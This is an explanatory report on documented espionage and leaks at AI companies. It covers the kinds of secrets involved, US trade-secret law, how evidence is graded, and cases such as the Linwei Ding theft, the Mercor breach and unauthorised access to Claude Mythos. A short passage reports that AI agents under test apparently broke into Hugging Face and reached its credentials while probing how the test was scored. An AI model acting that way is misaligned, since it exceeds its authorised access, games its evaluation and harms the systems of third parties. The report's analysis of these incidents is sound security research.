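# Documented espionage and leaks at AI companies, and the kinds of secrets taken

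## Which secrets does an AI company hold, and what counts as a documented case?

Espionage and leaks at AI companies are losses of confidential material. Some are thefts by outside intruders, employees leaving for a competitor, or people working for a state. Others happen because the company makes a mistake, or because customers collect a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. The companies affected include developers of large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and designers of the chips that run these models.

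A language model is software that contains a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, thousands of processors adjust the weights until the model predicts text well. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Many developers keep the finished weights on servers they control and let customers send questions over the internet. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, traces modern AI capabilities largely to three inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. A company may have secrets about each of these inputs and may also keep the finished model itself secret.

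AI companies hold two broad kinds of secrets. A capability asset is anything that helps its holder build or run a more powerful AI system. Safety knowledge is the methods, data and findings that a developer uses mainly to keep a model's behaviour safe or to measure its dangers. It matters which kind thieves have taken, because if capability assets leak without safety knowledge, powerful systems may spread to people who lack the means to restrain them.

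### The assets, from finished model to safety rules

Model weights are the closest thing to a finished product. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government might respond to AI threats, quotes earlier RAND work to explain why. The weights embody the computing power, processed data and refinements that went into training, so in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. The leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*. To run stolen weights, a thief needs suitable chips and software that fits the model's design. The thief could also remove the safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues warn, and would face none of the commercial or legal pressure that gives the original developer a reason to keep them.

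Source code covers the programs that train a model, serve it to customers, and run the products around it. Someone with the training code can see many of the developer's design choices and skip much of the engineering, but must still find the data and pay for the training run. Product code is less useful because a copied application still needs a model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) groups code with weights and data as sensitive components that developers should protect even while a computer is processing them.

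Training methods are the unpublished techniques and settings a developer uses to turn data and computing power into a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who use the wider term "algorithmic insights", report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, among language models that researchers evaluated between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company with a one-year lead in methods needs roughly a third of the computing power its competitors need for the same result. A thief who learns the methods gets the same saving but still needs his own chips and data.

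Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few locked-down servers, but a method may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, and it can also be found in documents, messages and researchers' heads. Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security for such secrets is likely more neglected than security for weights. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development, and they worry about the spread of methods partly because it would make a halt harder to enforce. Anyone who has the weights can also infer some of the methods behind them.

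AI infrastructure is the chips, networks and scheduling software that let thousands of processors train or run one model. A competitor with a large data centre could use stolen scheduling software to get more work out of its processors, although code for one company's chips may need heavy rewriting for another's. A stolen chip design is harder to put to use, because it requires a factory that can make the chip, and few factories can make the most advanced ones. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip comparable to the H100, an AI processor from the US company Nvidia.

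A thief who takes training data, such as example answers that experts were paid to write, still needs a model to train and the computing power to train it. Evaluation data consists of the private questions a developer uses to test its models. A rival who trains on these questions will get inflated scores, and one who only reads them learns what the developer is trying to improve.

The behaviour a model shows in its answers is also valuable, even though anyone who pays can see it. In distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This requires a student model, computing power and a great many answers, and it produces an imitation of the teacher. Business plans, such as launch dates, prices and customer lists, can help a competitor negotiate or time a product, but they don't provide an AI system.

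Safety knowledge comes last in this order because nobody can build a model from it alone. It includes refusal training (which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests), misuse filters, written rules for a model's behaviour, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. Another developer could use this material to make its own model safer. An attacker could use it to learn which requests get past the filters, which is most useful to someone who can reach the model only through its public service. Someone who has the weights can remove many of the safeguards by further training.

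The ranking is rough and depends on what the thief already has. A state with an advanced chip factory might well prefer a processor design to a finished model that will be out of date within a year.

### Five routes by which secrets leave

Security researchers divide the ways of attack quite finely. For training methods alone, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors in nine categories, and Salminen and Bruny, in *Picking AI’s brain*, a law firm's summary of RAND's earlier work on weights, describe categories that include vendor access, human intelligence and attacks specific to AI. For sorting cases that have already happened, five routes are enough:

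- Intrusion: an outsider breaks into the owner's computers.
- Employee theft: someone with legitimate access copies material and takes it away, whether on his own account or for a bribe.
- Loss through a supplier: the secret escapes from a contractor, cloud provider or software vendor that held it or had access to it.
- Exposure: the owner makes secret material reachable by mistake, for example by publishing the wrong file, so that nobody has to steal it.
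- Copying through a model's answers: a customer puts questions to the model on a large scale and trains another model on the replies.

Many incidents involve more than one route. This report classifies them by where the secret left the control of the people responsible for it. If a hacker breaks into a data contractor, the incident counts as a loss through a supplier. If a foreign firm recruits an engineer who then copies files, it counts as theft by an employee.

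Human routes deserve as much attention as technical ones. Participants in the 2026 RAND study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill and funding, from amateurs to the most capable states. These ratings are expert judgements about what attackers could do and don't measure how often such attacks have happened. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that employees may unintentionally give information away in casual talk or at conferences, which would count as exposure.

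### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

In US criminal cases, prosecutors usually have a choice between two federal offences, both concerning trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for these offences treat nearly all business, scientific and technical information, including program code, as a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

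The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, publishes model jury instructions. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* adds that the skills and talents a person develops at work are not trade secrets, although particular facts may be, even if the person carries them away only in memory. Hiring a rival's researcher is therefore not theft in itself, which matters in an industry where researchers often change employers.

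The table compares the two offences as they stand in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the section that follows it.

| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The defendant intends an economic benefit for someone other than the owner | The defendant intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
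| Injury to the owner | The defendant intends or knows that the offence will injure the owner | No such requirement |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No such requirement |
| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

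For both economic espionage and ordinary trade secret theft, the prosecution must also prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied, passed on or received the secret without authorisation. The difference between them is the benefit to a foreign state. The comment to the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* reserves that charge for cases with evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsors or coordinates. In those cases "any manner of benefit" is enough, economic or otherwise. For ordinary theft, the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* covers cases where the benefit is economic and goes to somebody else.

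A company can count as a foreign instrumentality, but only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. Proof that an engineer meant to help a private foreign start-up is not enough by itself. A federal judge acquitted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage on this element in August 2026 (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026), but his convictions for trade-secret theft stood.

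Attempt and conspiracy are crimes under both sections 1831 and 1832, and for these charges prosecutors need only show that the defendant reasonably believed the material was a trade secret, not that it was one. A conspiracy conviction therefore establishes that there was a plan, but not what, if anything, the plotters obtained. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* mentions computer fraud, wire fraud and the transport of stolen property as alternative charges for the same conduct. A search limited to sections 1831 and 1832 would miss cases brought only under those other laws.

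Trade secret statutes fit less well when no one steals the secret. If a company publishes a file by accident, a defendant may argue that the company did not take reasonable measures to protect it. Copying a model through its answers is harder to fit because the statutory definition of improper means includes misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy but excludes reverse engineering. The developer would arguably have to show that the copier did more than study what the model openly produced, for instance that he opened accounts under false names.

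### Five grades of evidence

A documented case needs a named owner, some description of the material, and a public source that stands behind the claim. Anonymous forum boasts and hypothetical attacks don't qualify. Among cases that do, the strength of the evidence varies widely.

| Grade | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Proved in court | A verdict, a guilty plea or a judge's finding that still stands |
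| Admitted by the victim | The owner confirms that the material left its control |
| Stated by a government | An agency or official asserts it on the record, outside a prosecution |
| Reported by the press | A news organisation reports it from its own sources, without confirmation from the owner |
| Only alleged | An indictment, a lawsuit or a public accusation, before any finding |

An indictment belongs in the lowest grade, although it comes from a government, because prosecutors have not yet proved its allegations. The grades in the middle of the table are more debatable. A government may have intelligence that no reporter could get, but outsiders often cannot check it, so a careful newspaper with several witnesses may sometimes be the better source.

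Each claim is graded separately, because one case may contain claims of different strength. Suppose a developer announces that someone sent its model millions of questions through fake accounts, and names a competitor as the culprit. The copying counts as admitted by the victim, which has the logs, but the competitor's guilt is only alleged until someone else confirms it. Prosecutors may likewise prove that a man took certain files but not whom he took them for. Appeals and later rulings can also move a claim down the table.

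### Capability, safety, mixed or neither

Each case also gets one of four codes, based on what left the owner's control. The code is "capability" if the material consists of capability assets, "safety" if it consists of safety knowledge, and "mixed" if it contains both. Customer records, salaries and business plans are coded "neither". Material that nobody has described, such as a mailbox with unknown contents, is also coded "neither", but only because information is lacking.

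Model weights count as capability. The weights also contain a trained assistant's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds them can run the model and train that tendency out. Answers that someone collects for distillation count as capability for a similar reason, unless they were clearly collecting refusals or probing the filters.

Some files are hard to classify under this scheme. A hypothetical example is a script that an employee copies on his last day. It loads a model that can so far only predict text and trains it on two sets of examples: 90,000 instructions with good answers, and 10,000 dangerous requests, each followed by a refusal. The top of the script lists settings that the developer found through expensive trial and error, including the proportion in which the two sets are mixed.

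The script counts as mixed because it contains both a capability asset and safety knowledge. It would still turn a text predictor into a useful assistant without the refusals, and would still teach a model what to decline without the instructions. The mixing proportion serves both purposes, because a model trained on too many refusals starts to reject harmless questions and one trained on too few complies with dangerous requests. The employee may have wanted only the useful assistant, but the coding is based on the file's contents because the public record often lacks evidence of motive.

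A second difficulty is that anyone who copies a developer's entire code base will probably take some refusal tests too. If that were enough to make a case mixed, nearly every large theft would qualify. A case therefore counts as mixed only when a public account names both kinds of material. This rule biases the results somewhat towards capability, because prosecutors and companies tend to describe the items they consider most valuable, and any safety files they leave out are not counted.

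## What have outside intruders taken?

In early 2023, a hacker got into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The breach became public in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two anonymous people who knew about the incident. The Star also ran the article, under the title *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

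### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

The hacker read an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies. According to the two people, the hacker did not reach the systems where the company keeps and builds its models, and so did not get model weights or the code behind OpenAI's systems. The Times article gives no example of anything the hacker read, though researchers may well discuss training methods in a staff forum.

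OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*, which carries a Reuters summary of the New York Times story. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the breach a threat to national security, because they thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

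That belief about the hacker calls for some caution, because the executives reached it without a police investigation and the article doesn't explain how. A private individual can also sell what he finds to a government or anyone else. But the executives had seen evidence that outsiders haven't seen.

The breach's grade is "reported by the press" because OpenAI's spokesperson answered the Times about a former employee, but her published remarks neither confirm nor deny the theft. The code is "capability", but the evidence for it is weak, because the only description of the material is that it concerned the design of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and employees discussing new technology around that time could have written about how to train such a model, how to make it refuse dangerous requests, or both. The forum's contents are unknown, so we can't tell whether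 the hacker read any discussion of safety.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Some employees took the breach as a warning that China or another adversary could steal OpenAI's technology. Afterwards, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI systems, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to keep its secrets from the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries. He has also said that OpenAI's security was too weak to protect key secrets if foreign agents infiltrated the company.

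OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the company fired him for leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the company fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. Both sides therefore name a leak as the stated reason, but they disagree about whether the memo played a part.

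The breach only partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument. If a private individual could read the staff forum, a well-funded intelligence service presumably could too. But the hacker did not reach the models, which OpenAI may have guarded far better than the forum. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company began investing in security years before ChatGPT. By mid-2024 OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency.

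People quoted in the same article doubted that stolen designs would do much damage at the time. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said that her company's latest technology would probably not cause great harm to society in someone else's hands. She called it "really speculative" whether it might help a bad actor later on. The Times also mentioned studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI systems were not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, argued that even unlikely outcomes call for serious attention if their impact would be high enough.

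Amodei was talking about the misuse of a 2024 model. Even if her assessment is correct, the forum's contents could still be valuable to a state or competitor that wants to use stolen training methods to build stronger models.

### Microsoft's email

Microsoft, which backs OpenAI and develops its own AI products, disclosed in January 2024 that a Russian state-backed group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into a small share of its corporate email accounts and taken messages. The accounts included those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft said that the group had first looked for information about itself, and that the company had found no evidence of access to source code or AI systems.

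In March 2024 Microsoft said the breach was worse than it had first reported. The group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft did not link that code to its AI work.

The theft of the emails and the access to code are both "admitted by the victim", so this case is better established than OpenAI's. But it is weaker evidence about AI secrets, because the Russian group apparently started by looking for what Microsoft knew about Russian hacking, and the contents of most of the emails are not public. The code is labelled "neither" because there is too little information to classify it.

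Chinese hackers also used Microsoft's systems to reach their target, the networks of the US federal government, as Microsoft president Brad Smith told Congress in June 2024. The Times article in The Star cites his testimony as a reason that fears of Chinese hacking at US technology companies are not unreasonable.

### What state-backed hackers have sought

Google's threat analysts track many "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled groups, usually working for a state, that stay in their victims' networks for a long time. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that the analysts did not see any of these groups attack a frontier model directly during 2025. They did see frequent copying of models through their answers, by private companies and researchers around the world. They suggest that when a developer sells access to a model,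 someone who wants its abilities can question it through the ordinary customer interface instead of breaking in.

The finding about state-backed groups covers only attacks on models and AI products, and only those that Google detected from groups it tracks. It would not include a spy reading a researcher's email or copying a chip design. Google presumably also sees more of what happens on its own systems than on OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

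Four months later, Google described a campaign that illustrates the gap. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes break-ins at research institutions in the United States and Canada by a group that Google labels UNC6508. The earliest known break-in dates from September 2023, and the activity at one medical research institution continued until November 2025. The hackers were therefore active throughout the year in which Google saw no direct attack on a frontier model. The two findings are compatible because none of the known victims, which included hospitals, universities and military health institutions, developed frontier models.

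Google recovered the search terms that the hackers used to pick out emails to steal, which showed what the group wanted. The list had nearly 150 terms, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*, including the phone numbers and email addresses of particular people. Its subjects included artificial intelligence, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and medical research. Most of the terms concerned defence and technology, as Whitsell and colleagues report, but the list also included chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in the Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025. The list seems to come from an intelligence service that collects for many customers, including one interested in AI.

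The search terms are evidence of what the group hoped to find, but they don't establish that any email about AI matched or that a matching email contained anything of value. Google has not named the institutions or described a stolen AI document, so it is unclear whether the group obtained a training method, a medical prediction tool, a study of AI safety or none of these.

Google has high confidence that UNC6508 was behind the activity, but the group's link to the Chinese state is less certain. To support that link, Whitsell and colleagues cite the similarity between the group's interests and those of earlier Chinese state espionage. Luke McNamara, a Google analyst, told reporters that the methods were broadly consistent with Chinese-linked hacking over many years. iTnews reports that China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Beijing regularly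 denies carrying out or condoning such hacking.

Google reported on the group again on 8 September 2026, this time with more emphasis on AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google described UNC6508 as specifically targeting proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions. The June analysis presents AI as one of the group's several interests, so it doesn't support the conclusion that the group was mainly after AI secrets.

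Google also suspects UNC6508 of installing open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, on cloud computers that the group had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). The hackers took computing power but no AI secrets. Running the models themselves reduced the risk that a commercial AI provider would notice their activity.

### Extortion gangs

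Criminals have also stolen AI material to extort its owners. Incident responders at Google's subsidiary Mandiant worked on several such cases in North America and Europe in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attackers took proprietary models, source code and prompts, and threatened to publish them. The victims included technology, pharmaceutical and media companies, and a healthcare company that had its own model stolen.

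The clearest example of a theft from an AI business involves a company that makes software for generating media. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that intruders took the company's source code, prompts, "skills", model scripts and secrets. Skills are packaged instructions that tell an AI system how to do a particular kind of task, and "secrets" in this context usually means passwords and access keys. Nearly all of this helps someone run or rebuild the company's product, so the theft would be classified as "capability".

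Prompts are a possible exception. A company's standing instructions to its model may explain how to produce a good video, and may also state which videos it must refuse to make. Google's description, as Mitchell relays it, doesn't go into that detail. An extortionist has little reason to care about the difference, because he wants whatever the victim would pay most to keep private, which could be a model, a customer list or an embarrassing internal memo.

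Google did not name the companies, so these thefts don't meet the standard for a documented case. They are still better evidence than a rumour, because Mandiant's staff investigated the break-ins directly and a security firm would risk its reputation by inventing them. But Mandiant sees only the companies that call for help, and Google sells security services, so these cases don't show how common such thefts are.

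Many intruders want to use an AI system and have no interest in how it works. Mitchell, reporting on the same Google findings, writes that demand in criminal markets for stolen accounts with Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools rose sharply in 2026, and average prices more than doubled. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the criminal group TeamPCP, which Google labels UNC6780, collects login details for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how TeamPCP attacks AI software to get into a company's wider network, which can lead to extortion.

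### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. The added code collected login details from the computers it reached. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* cites SecurityWeek's report that the tampered versions were online for only about 40 minutes. But developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day.

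The attack on LiteLLM affected Mercor, a three-year-old start-up valued at $10 billion. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce data for improving AI models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed the breach to Fortune, describing itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data. It was not clear how the gang had got it, although security researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP had begun to work with Lapsus$.

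For the AI developers, this counts as a loss through a supplier. A data supplier may hold several customers' secrets at once. It has the examples that experts wrote and probably the instructions that told them what to write and how to grade a model's answers. A competitor who read those instructions could learn what each developer was trying to teach its next model. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) therefore treats the incident as a possible exposure of training methods as well as personal data.

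Mercor's confirmation covers much less than that. The claims about the breach, as they stood in April 2026, have very different support:

| What intruders reached or took | Who stands behind the claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Some part of Mercor's systems | Mercor, in its statement to Fortune | Admitted by the victim |
| Chat messages, internal tickets, and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems | Lapsus$ posted samples, which TechCrunch described | Reported by the press |
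| Up to four terabytes of data, with source code and database records | Lapsus$ | Only alleged |
| Contractors' personal data, including biometrics and screenshots | Contractors who are suing Mercor | Only alleged |
| Customers' datasets and details of their AI projects | Unconfirmed reports online | Only alleged |

The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports the contractors' claims and at least seven class-action lawsuits. The screenshots could also matter to the AI developers, because one taken during paid work might show the task itself, and with it part of a customer's training data.

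Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the intrusion, and other large developers began to reconsider their own work with the company, according to TechRepublic's summary of a WIRED report. OpenAI continued its projects but began checking whether its proprietary training data had been exposed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also investigated. Meta's pause is weak evidence of what the intruders took, because a careful customer would stop work before it knew the answer.

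If the customers' data did leave Mercor, it should be classified as "capability", or possibly "mixed". It could be "mixed" because AI developers need experts to write dangerous questions and judge refusals as well as to solve legal and medical problems, and the public accounts don't describe which projects Mercor ran for whom. Personal data about contractors would be classified as "neither".

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

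Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that information from the Mercor breach had helped a group of outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. Anthropic considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, so it had limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, to let them strengthen their defences first. Anthropic had used the model to find a security flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox web browser.

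Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced this plan. Bloomberg relied on documentation its reporters had viewed and on a person familiar with the matter, who would not be named for fear of reprisal.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes two advantages the group had. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group also knew about Anthropic's past practices from the Mercor leak, which helped it guess where the new model was. If Bloomberg is right, at least one kind of information about a Mercor customer got out and proved useful within weeks. That information was modest, since knowing where a company tends to put its models doesn't help anyone build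 one.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relays Bloomberg's account that the group may also have been able to access a number of Anthropic's other proprietary models. Anthropic's statement confirms the inquiry but not the access, so the grade for this case is "reported by the press".

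According to news accounts, the group could put questions to Mythos and read its answers, but the weights stayed on computers that Anthropic or its vendors controlled. Several headlines nevertheless said that the model had leaked. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, also distinguishes the group's access from a wholesale theft of the model. Anthropic could end such access by closing an account or moving the model, but it could not recall a copy of the weights if one were stolen.

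The group apparently used Mythos for harmless tasks and avoided cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Hart explains that the members mostly wanted to try out a new model, and that hacking with it might have alerted Anthropic. David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if people from an online forum could get in, then China already had. This is a guess about what a capable state would do, and he offered no evidence that it had happened. His stronger argument is that thousands of employees at the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, and any of them could have leaked it.

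Opinions also differ on how much harm unauthorised users could have done. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", though he runs a competitor and has an interest in saying so. Lindner himself was unsure how much of the danger was real. The 271 flaws Mozilla repaired suggest that the model was good at finding weaknesses, which an attacker could also have used it to do. The apparent danger has grown considerably since mid-2024, when Daniela Amodei thought that Anthropic's technology would probably do no great harm in other hands.

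Under the strict definitions, this incident is coded "capability" because the group gained the use of a capability asset. But the group also got around a safety measure, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos to prevent misuse. The group caused this safety failure without learning anything about how Anthropic trains its models to behave safely or tests them for danger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

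In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI system had broken into its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI soon found that its AI agents had probably done this during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Material about such a test could count as safety knowledge, because the test measures a dangerous ability, but Hugging Face did not describe what the datasets contained, so the case counts as "neither".

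## What did the Google engineer Linwei Ding take, and what was proved?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential documents to a private account, while preparing to join one AI company in China and found another. He didn't need to break in, because he already had permission to read most of the documents. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August, and both sides have appealed.

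### What the documents described

Google trains large models, including Gemini, in data centres where thousands of chips work together. In each step of training, the chips split a batch of text, and each one calculates how the model's weights should change to predict its share better. The chips then exchange their results, so they all begin the next step with the same updated weights. If the calculation, the memory or the network is slow, expensive chips sit idle.

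The documents Ding took explained how Google keeps its processors busy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the version of the charges that went to trial, groups the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designed to speed up the calculations in AI models.

The first category covers the inner workings of the TPU, including its instruction sets, the basic commands the chip can carry out. The chip has four main parts. The TensorCore does most of the calculation. The BarnaCore or SparseCore speeds up work on data made up mostly of zeros, which the chip can skip. A third part gives the chip access to its high-bandwidth memory, and a fourth links it to other TPUs so they can exchange results.

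The second category covers the machines that hold several TPUs and the larger systems Google builds by mounting these machines on racks and connecting the racks. The third is the design of the TPU software, which manages the resources inside a chip, passes data between chips, and assigns groups of connected chips to different jobs.

Google buys its graphics processing units (GPUs) from another company, so the secrets in the fourth and fifth categories were about what Google had built around them. Its engineers had designed machines to hold the GPUs, a system to supply thousands of them with power, cooling and network connections, and software that lets them communicate and divides the work among them.

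The last two categories concern the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over the network traffic an ordinary server's central processor would otherwise handle. Google's card contains a component, designed by Google, that moves large amounts of data across a network with little delay. In a training run, this kind of card shortens the time that processors in one machine wait for results from another. Ding had the specifications for the component and the design of the card's software.

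Another program, the Cluster Management System, sets the order in which tasks run and assigns them to hardware. Prosecutors called it the "brain" of the data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the original set of charges, listed its design as a separate secret. The later version has no separate category for it, but the third and fifth categories include software that allocates groups of chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen secrets included details of the software that "orchestrates thousands of chips into a supercomputer".

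All seven categories are AI infrastructure, so the case gets the code "capability". They cover specifications, design documents and operating details, but don't mention finished program code. Anyone who obtained the documents would have learned how Google solved many difficult problems, but would still have had to write the software and, to copy the TPU, find a factory that could make it.

Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They said he had undercut a decade of Google's work. Some of the secrets were chip designs that Google intended to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially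 overturned* (2026).

### How he copied them

Ding joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software that helped GPUs run machine learning efficiently, and for his job he was authorised to access confidential information about the company's data centres.

Ding began copying internal documents on 21 May 2022. On his company laptop, he copied their contents into Apple Notes, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal account on Google's cloud service.

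Google monitored and logged certain transfers of data out of its network. Prosecutors said routing the data through Apple Notes helped Ding avoid immediate detection, but they did not explain why in the indictments. One likely reason is that a PDF made from a note would not carry the original document's name or confidentiality label. The uploads continued at intervals until 2 May 2023, and Google did not discover them until the end of that year.

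### Rongshu and Zhisuan

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to make software for speeding up machine learning on GPUs. According to the emails, Rongshu had offered to make him chief technology officer, with a salary of 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), a bonus and shares. Ding stayed in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023 and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. In April 2023, Rongshu's chief executive told potential investors that Ding was its chief technology officer.

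By the end of May Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It proposed to build a cluster management system for training large AI models, which would do the same job as the Google program that prosecutors called the brain of the data centres. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, and in November he presented Zhisuan at its investor conference in Beijing. A few days later he sent colleagues a company document that mentioned their experience with Google's computing platform and then included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to Bloomberg Government, he also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology.

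Ding did not tell Google about either company. He offered investors a copy of his employer's technology, which is strong evidence of a commercial motive. His statements to them are weaker evidence of what he could have built, since founders often exaggerate when raising money.

The evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese state dates from late 2023. In November he circulated a presentation that cited national policies favouring AI development. In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. The U.S. Department of Justice describes such programmes as state-sponsored schemes that offer salaries, research funds and other incentives to people who bring knowledge from abroad. Ding wrote that his product would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month indicates that the company intended to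 sell its services to state-controlled bodies, including government agencies and universities.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors also presented evidence at trial that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom machine learning chips.

### How Google found out

Around 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and that he did not intend to leave Google. He then signed a statement saying he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the earlier uploads.

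Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. If so, he downloaded them after signing the statement that he had deleted everything.

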